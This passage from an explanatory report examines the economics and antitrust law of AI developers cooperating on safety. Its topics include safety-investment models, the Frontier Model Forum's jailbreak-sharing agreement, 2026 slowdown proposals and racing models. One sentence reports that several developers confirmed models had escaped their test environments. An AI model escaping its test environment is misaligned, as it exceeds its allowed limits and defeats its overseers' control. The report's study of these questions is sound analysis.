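2. Each downstream firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on making its own version safer.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The model lowers the downstream firms' production costs, but accidents raise them through fines or lost reputation. More safety data makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. A firm's own data helps only that firm. The provider's data helps them all, but each item is less useful to a firm because it does not come from that firm's line of business.

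Downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from that transfer. This matches the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, because no downstream firm's safety work spills over to another, so *β* is in effect zero.

Competing firms may invest more in safety data than would maximise industry profit, but still less than would maximise *market welfare*, which Tsoy defines as industry profit plus the benefit to consumers, without counting any harm that accidents do to them. Suppose three firms sell moderate substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the level of safety data that maximises industry profit is 100, Tsoy's formulas give 129 when the firms choose separately and 141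 for the level that maximises market welfare. If the products are nearly identical (0.9 on the scale), the figures are 162 and 155, so the firms invest more than is best for market welfare. With only two firms, investment never exceeds the level that maximises market welfare.

The provider may invest too little, because it can recover the value of its investment only through fees. Suppose it can bargain for half of the surplus, the firms pay a fixed subscription, and the useful part of its data grows with the square root of the amount it collects. As long as the firms also add data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would all be better off if they paid it to collect more, but each negotiates separately and only after the provider has invested.

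The shortfall does not necessarily make products less safe. As long as the downstream firms add their own data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, and the total stays the same, but they waste money by duplicating work that the provider could have done once. Safety depends on the provider's investment only when that investment is large enough that the firms add nothing. A provider with a strong bargaining position may then even invest more than the industry would want, because it profits from the firms' rivalry.

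Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the finding that competition encourages safety applies mainly to their customers. Tsoy argues informally that more providers would lower fees without changing investment, if firms find it costly to switch. Total investment in safety is generally lower among firms that use a freely downloadable model instead, because no provider invests on their behalf.

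### Rules for providers and for downstream firms

Tsoy considers several ways for a regulator to raise safety investment, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for downstream products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms already do; the provider does not cut back | Firms may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
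| Minimum investment by the provider | The provider invests more; total investment never falls | The provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies | Rises if the subsidy goes to whoever determines the total | Public spending |

A moderate minimum requirement for the provider also raises the industry's profit while downstream firms are still adding their own data, because it reduces duplication. A subsidy to the provider could do the same, and the government could recover part of its spending by taxing the firms that benefit.

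Moving existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the firms for the risk it takes on. New liability gives the provider and the firms more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces sales and the value of further safety work. This reduction can outweigh the added incentive if most of the new liability is for accidents that more data would not prevent.

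Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyze a provider that builds a model to some level of safety and a specialist firm that can then improve it. In their analysis, if the rules apply only to the downstream specialist, a weak safety minimum for the final product can make it less safe than having no rule at all.

For example, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally, and adding *x* units costs a party *x*². Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, the final level is 2 and each earns 3. If the law requires only a final level of at least 1.8, the provider can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.8 alone. The provider then earns 3.6 and the specialist 0.36, which is still better for the specialist than abandoning the product. If the law instead requires at least 1.2 from the provider and a final level of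 at least 2.4, each adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. Laufer and colleagues describe such a pair of rules as a commitment device, because it holds both parties to more safety work than either would do on its own.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. It probably also matters when the parties bargain. In Laufer's model they agree how to split the revenue before the provider invests, so the provider can cut its safety work without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model they bargain afterwards, so a provider that has left more work to its customers has to charge them less. A regulator relying on rules for downstream firms would therefore need to know whether developers' contracts adjust to how safe their models turn out to be.

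### Too little for whom

Competing firms do more safety work than they would choose together when customers notice the result, pay for it and cannot get it from a competitor. An agreement on such work might only help developers do less of it, which would usually harm the public. Firms do too little, even for the industry's own interests, when most of the benefit goes to competitors or when a provider has to fund work that mainly raises its customers' profits. In these cases, developers have a reason to cooperate, and the public benefits if they keep competing on price.

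Neither standard is a reliable substitute for the other. Tsoy finds that counting the harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of investment, because a safer product attracts more use, and more use can mean more accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms, judged by joint profit, may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long in order to learn from a competitor's experience. In some cases the joint-profit standard coincides with the public interest, and they find that competition can still lead firms to deploy too early.

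The market models give little reason for optimism about work that prevents catastrophes, because customers hardly pay for it. The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes could provide some of the missing incentive. If the insurer were a mutual company owned by the developers, joining it would in effect mean joining a safety research venture.

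## The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

Most of the leading American developers already belong to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. It funds outside research and passes confidential warnings between its members, which is much less cooperation than the joint research in the economic models. Antitrust law makes some deeper kinds of cooperation risky, and any agreement between competitors requires spending on lawyers, monitoring and secrecy.

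### Members, money and grants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. These six were still the only members in June 2026, according to the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee. The Forum is a nonprofit in the US tax category for trade associations, and it has a policy against lobbying. It does not appear to publish its budget or staff size.

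The Forum's grants come from the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The British Alignment Project, by comparison, has £27 million. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

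The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, it approached researchers and paid them to develop new ways of evaluating frontier models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the money to research on models already deployed. The second round, announced in December 2025, drew over 100 proposals. Meserole testified that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, so little of the original fund may be left unless donors have added money. The Forum has reserved the remainder for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

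### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

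Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum describes the scope as narrow, covering major risks to national security and public safety. The Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle that scope and the legal protections. It also tried out briefings on members' publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies.

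A warning about a jailbreak is non-rival, but the Forum can keep it from outsiders. Excluding outsiders gives developers a reason to join, though not necessarily to contribute. A member can read the others' warnings and submit few of its own, since each one takes staff time to write and reveals a weakness to competitors.

### The Forum in 2026

In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers.

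In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections for companies that share. Meserole repeated the request in June, asking for guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow. He also wanted the government to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to concentrate on the most useful warnings, so that important ones would not be missed among many others.

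Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by the end of September, after July's break-in at Hugging Face, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. All four companies belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously, but it is unclear whether they used the agreement to warn one another.

Three of the four are instead planning another organisation. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American brokers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.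 They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. According to a Chinese summary of that article, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself.

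It is hard to tell whether the Forum has made any model safer. The Forum says that the shared information has supported its members' efforts to improve safety and security, but its update doesn't include how many warnings members exchanged or what they changed as a result. The summer's incidents do not prove that the sharing failed, because there might have been more without it. The Forum could provide better evidence without revealing any secrets by publishing how many jailbreaks members reported, how many of those also worked on another member's model, and how long the other member took to fix the problem.

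### How the law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model has not made one. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts have also refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation.

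If there is an agreement, the court applies one of two main standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning the court presumes they are harmful and does not weigh the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, the court uses the *rule of reason* and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts sometimes make an exception to the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry could not offer its product without some cooperation, as with sports leagues, which need common rules.

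Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. If a joint project qualifies, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

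This is the main reason why sharing test results is less risky than agreeing to delay a product. Two developers that share results can each still release a model whenever they like, and they go on competing for customers. If they agree to delay, customers have to wait for a better product, and the agreement may count as a restriction on output. Felstead compares four versions of a pause, taken from a proposal by Alaga and Schuett:

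| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test | Considerable; a court may find it illegal per se |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and one model's failure obliges all of them to pause | Still a possible restriction on output, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
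| A law requires the pause | None |

Sharing also carries risk. A test report that revealed a planned price or release date would give competitors commercially sensitive information. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

More expensive safety work could also tempt developers into a clearly illegal agreement. They might promise not to undercut one another's prices, so that each could afford its safety research. Felstead warns that courts could treat this as price fixing, even if the developers meant well.

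Felstead proposes that Congress extend the research Act to pauses made in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, provided they are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. It may already cover some of what the Forum's members exchange, but he thinks an explicit exemption for AI would be safer.

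### Guidance and lawsuits in 2026

Companies have had no general federal guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines from 2000. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose participants together held at most 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly have exceeded that limit.

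In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance, including on sharing information and data. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

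The developers disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

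On 18 September, before any guidance had appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and the heads of the other three publicly supported it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They may struggle to prove that a series of public statements was an agreement. But the companies have to pay lawyers even if they win, and private plaintiffs can sue whatever the Justice Department and the FTC think of safety cooperation.

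### Protection for the companies already in the lead

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", in which leading companies make it harder for others to compete.

A safety standard can have this effect even if its authors mean well. If every frontier model had to pass a $20 million audit, one audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20% of the revenue of a newcomer with $100 million. The companies that write the standard also decide which models count as frontier models and which tests suit them. OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025 that a developer's tests can unintentionally favour its own models. According to 李, critics of the planned standards authority worry that developers of freely downloadable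 models would have little say in it.

Commercial and safety motives can also be hard to separate. Semafor cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. One way to copy a model, called distillation, is to train a new model on the answers of a better one. Meserole points out that the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards, which is a real danger. But copies also compete with the three companies' own models, so the companies would have a reason to cooperate against copying even if the copies were safe.

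Plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but object to competitors arranging this among themselves. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes their complaint that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei's supporters could reply that a developer acting alone would fall behind its competitors, which is the problem cooperation is meant to solve.

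The worry about incumbents is strongest for agreements on release dates, prices or membership, and much weaker for shared warnings, especially if newcomers can get them too. Wider sharing would also improve safety, because an excluded developer might cause the disaster that the members are trying to prevent. But members-only benefits give developers a reason to join and pay. A reasonable compromise would be to give urgent warnings to every developer and reserve expensive test suites for those that help fund them.

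### The fixed cost of an agreement

An agreement needs lawyers to check what members may share, someone to monitor whether they keep their promises, and secure systems to protect the information. Much of this costs the same even when members gain little, as with the fishing fleets' inspectors and patrols, so an agreement is worthwhile only while the gain exceeds these costs.

In the basic public-good model, each of the three developers gains 8/*c* a year from cooperating on safety research, where *c* is the effort cost. Suppose the agreement costs each of them 3 a year to run.

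| Effort cost (*c*) | Gain per developer | Gain after the fixed cost | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | None |

The agreement no longer benefits the developers once *c* exceeds about 2.7, however patient they are. Without the fixed cost, a discount factor of 0.5 would sustain it at every effort cost, if a breach led to a permanent return to separate choice. With the fixed cost, the agreement can collapse before *c* reaches 2.7. Developers with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep to it at *c* = 2 but not above about 2.4, because the higher effort cost leaves them with too little to lose by cheating.

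The result is different when a higher effort cost makes cooperation more valuable. In the earlier example of three developers sharing a test suite, the gain first rises with the cost of the suite and then falls. If the agreement costs the three of them 9 in total, sharing is worthwhile when the suite costs between 4.5 and 27. More expensive tests could therefore lead developers either to start cooperating or to stop.

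The law affects the size of the fixed cost. Suppose the fixed cost of 3 comes entirely from a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over a harm of 20, for which a developer would have to pay triple, or 60. If the agreement qualified for the research Act, the developer would pay only 20, and the expected cost would fall to 1. The highest effort cost at which the agreement is worth having would then rise from 2.7 to 8. Clear guidelines could have a similar effect on many agreements at once. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance, but Felstead considers this more burdensome, and each new proposal would need its own review.

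The Forum's members cannot recover the year of legal work that went into their 2025 agreement, so they should keep the agreement as long as the gain from it exceeds its running costs. The gain from a new agreement would also have to exceed the cost of negotiating it. A rise in effort cost could therefore prevent developers from making a new agreement but leave the existing one in place.

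## Agreements to slow down while safety work catches up

Developers can share tests and research to speed up safety work, or they can agree to slow down capability work until safety catches up. In an agreement to slow down, each developer contributes restraint and gives up the profit a better model would have earned. Restraint therefore costs more as AI becomes more profitable, even if chip prices and researchers' salaries stay the same.

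### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the industry, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on 12 September.

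On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that the single-page text names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

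Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

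Amodei also wants a law, and two of the five principles that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concern speed. One would limit how fast AI systems can help to build their successors. Anthropic already bars a new frontier model from such work for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The other principle would pace the most capable models in general. Rather than cap their compute, Amodei would forbid developers to train or release models above a certain capability without matching safeguards, according to a Chinese version of the UA.News article (*OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*).

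OpenAI's Altman and Brockman replied within hours. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. According to the same UA.News article, they did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is its starting level plus its progress since then. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

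There is no danger while both firms are at or below the line. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the line. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because the existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose competitor has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

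e^(*αA* − *βB*), with *α* greater than *β*.

A firm's profit rises at the rate *α* with its own progress and falls at the rate *β* with its competitor's progress. Both firms discount future profit at the rate *r*.

Two firms that are level on the safety line can *pace*, which means advancing at speed *g* with no risk, or they can race. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the *effective hazard*. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make an endless race from the line worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. If *R* is the value of that race for each unit of current profit, then

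effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing is not an equilibrium |

The first cutoff is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing. The second cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets from racing when its competitor will race anyway. It is higher by (1 − *g*)*β*, the growth that a racing firm takes from its competitor and leaves out of its calculation.

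In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the risk so that the effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that are level each earn 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345, or 14% less, if both race.

Suppose one firm is on the safety line and its competitor is slightly behind. The leader can slow to the pace of safety work until the competitor catches up. If the competitor will then keep to that pace too, slowing is worth 0.370 to the leader, more than the 0.345 from racing. If the competitor will keep racing, slowing is worth 0.3396 and racing 0.3448, so the leader races.

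Whether the leader slows down depends entirely on what it expects its competitor to do, so trust is enough to sustain cooperation here, unlike in the funding example at the start. Firms might even reach the pacing equilibrium without a contract, which would lower the antitrust risk. Public endorsements of a slower pace could help create the necessary expectations, although the plaintiffs in September's antitrust lawsuit call these endorsements an illegal agreement.

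Pacing is harder to start late. If the firms are already far above the line, pausing until safety catches up means a long period of risk without growth, and they do better to keep racing. In the example, with a constant risk of 0.9, level firms that have raced beyond the line for more than about 0.12 units of time would no longer stop.

### When restraint becomes more expensive

Development has no direct cost in this model. A firm that slows down gives up only profit, and *α* measures how much its profit depends on its own progress. To illustrate, we can keep *β*, *r* and *g* as they are, set the risk above the line to a constant 0.9, and vary *α*.

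| *α* | Payoff per firm, pacing | Payoff per firm, racing | Equilibrium | Gain per firm from moving to pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.364 | 0.294 | Pacing | None; firms can pace without an agreement |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Either | 0.055 if they would otherwise race |
| 2.5 | 0.444 | 0.417 | Either | 0.028 if they would otherwise race |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.526 | Racing | None; racing pays more |

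When firms lose little by holding back, they don't need an agreement. As they lose more, an agreement becomes useful at first and then stops being useful. The firms in the last row would gain nothing from slowing down, but the public might gain a great deal, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster.

A direct cost of development would give firms more reason to slow down. Suppose that racing uses up 10% of a firm's profit and moving at half speed uses up 5%. A leader whose competitor is racing would then get 0.313 by slowing down and 0.310 by racing, so it would slow down even without trust. Expensive compute would partly replace an agreement, as expensive fishing days do. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, sees a similar incentive in the developers' finances, because each stronger model costs much more than the last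 and investors can more easily see a route to profit if the race slows.

Faster safety research also means that firms give up less growth by keeping to the safety line. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the original example, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant risk of 0.9 is enough to rule out racing. Shared safety research could therefore make an agreement on pace easier to reach. However, if the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the line, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed, so the firms in their model cannot speed up safety research by moving staff to it, which Anthropic says it is doing during its delay.

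### Capabilities that competitors cannot see

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag. A new capability stays hidden from the competitor, and produces neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore race for the whole lag before its competitor notices. By then it has a lead that the competitor can never close, because both firms have the same top speed. The competitor can still punish the cheating firm by racing in response, but the lag delays that punishment.

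In the example with a constant risk of 0.9, pacing holds if the lag is no more than about 0.61 units of time. With a lag of 1, a developer gets 0.410 by cheating and 0.400 by pacing. When risk is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness would sustain pacing, and when it is above the upper cutoff, the lag does not matter. Openness is therefore most useful at intermediate risk, where embedded evaluators could report progress before release.

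An argument against rules that delay only a model's release is that they lengthen the period in which competitors cannot see what a developer has, if training continues meanwhile. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts what a developer does with a new model inside the company.

### A prize for arriving first

Fudenberg and Koh show when developers might race but do not estimate how much faster they would go. Gan tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which extends the earlier one-company model to three companies racing through the same stages of development. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5% and the rest serves customers.

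A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, half of the industry's value goes to a single winner. Arriving early makes a developer more likely, but not certain, to win. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a competitor by 2.5.

Delay lowers the danger because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. Gan measures this by the hazard, added up over the whole race, that one more month of delay removes. As developers slow down, each further month removes less, and they stop slowing when it no longer removes enough to be worth the wait. The amount that they require differs greatly:

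- Under a common rule, which sets one research share for everyone to maximise their joint payoff, a month's delay has to remove only 0.25% to make up for receiving the payoff later.
- A developer choosing alone counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75%.
- The chance of winning the prize adds another 7.5%, which brings the requirement to about 8.3%.

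The table also shows what would happen if only one of the two causes of racing disappeared. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute in capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choice, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choice, but early arrival brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
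| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 points (91%), but removing it after developers already count the whole hazard closes only 27 (39%). The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of the hazard reinforce each other: a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to it.

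Gan's payoff formula gives each developer an expected payoff about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. But each would gain even more by speeding up while the others followed the rule, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

The White House accord leaves every developer free to choose its speed. Its audits could lead developers to do more safety work, but faster racing would offset some of the benefit. If every developer had to put 25% of its compute into safety, they would raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule on speed applied as well. If safety research became more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

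Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress favours restraint, which seems to contradict Gan. In their model, a firm can avoid all risk by staying on the safety line, and it gives up less by doing so when the line advances faster. In Gan's model, no speed is safe, and better safety research leaves less danger for a further month of delay to remove, so developers see less reason to wait. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether developers could know that a certain level of capability was safe.

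### What the 18 and 69 months rest on

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from the model of one company, and Gan assumes the size of the prize. Gan also assumes that racing developers choose a research share of 50%, and sets the importance of arriving early to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for a prize to make developers race this fast, but it cannot show that a prize has this effect.

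The results also change with the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a gap of 21 percentage points. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%, so the neglected share of the hazard becomes the larger cause. If the race at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no contest of this kind would lead developers to choose the assumed 50%.

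Compute doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the 69 months even a research share of 0.06% is more than all the compute a developer had at the start. The long delay is attractive partly because the model assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate for almost six years, and partly because the developers' payoffs exclude anything they earn or lose from customers during that time. A rule that could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months would set the research share at 7.7% and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

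### Publishing capability findings

In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately would end the contest, because nobody could get ahead. Each finding would also make every developer's models more capable, so the developer that produced it would have to consider all the added danger. Because of this second effect, publication would cut research to 0.06% of compute, the same level as under the common rule. Removing the contest alone would cut it only to 0.33%.

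In practice, developers publish their research late and incompletely. By Gan's figures, a developer that kept its findings private for six months would raise its odds against a competitor by 57%. If developers never published their research, they would have as much reason to race as before. The model also covers only the risk that developers lose control of their systems, not the risk that other people use published methods to do harm. None of this applies to safety findings, which developers can publish without giving up a lead in capability, but publishing them would not end the race either.

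### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could instead share some of its technology on condition that a competitor holds back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a bargain between two states. Each period, a state decides whether to fund research. Research may produce a small, immediately useful advance, and enough advances lead to a transformative system that benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

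Under the bargain, the lagging state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. Accidents become less frequent because only one state is experimenting.

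Money would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid by instalments, the laggard would eventually fall so far behind that the leader no longer needed to pay. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and resume the race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

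The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether a bargain is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a bargain works only if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it will not share. If small advances are worth little compared with what research costs, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any bargain, and this should be more likely when research costs more.

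The title of Stafford and Trager's paper refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power when they agree not to build weapons. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances also contributed to this. Some critics think civilian help spread weapons technology. This objection would be stronger for AI, where a technique that improves an ordinary product may also bring a transformative system closer. The parties would need a way to decide which discoveries to share, which Stafford and Trager leave for later work.

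### Competitors outside the agreement

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Some American competitors are not visibly slowing down. Google endorsed a slower pace in September but has released four frontier models since mid-October. These releases do not show how fast Google is training new models, since it may have started work on those four much earlier.

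How much an outsider matters depends on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety line gains by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never does. Between the cutoffs the objection is correct, but the leader in the example would lose only 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing, which a modest advantage in hiring or customers' trust could offset.

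Gan's figures are less encouraging. If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace, its competitors reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

A larger agreement would do more. Suppose two of Gan's three developers follow the common rule and the third keeps its research share at 50%. The chance of catastrophe would be about 39%, or about 45% if the third raised its share to the maximum of 95%, so restraint by the other two would still be useful. But the outsider would get most of the benefit, as with the fishing fleets, since with its share at 50% it would have about a 96% chance of winning the prize. The two members would still expect slightly more than in a race among all three, because they are more likely to survive, but either could do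 better by leaving.

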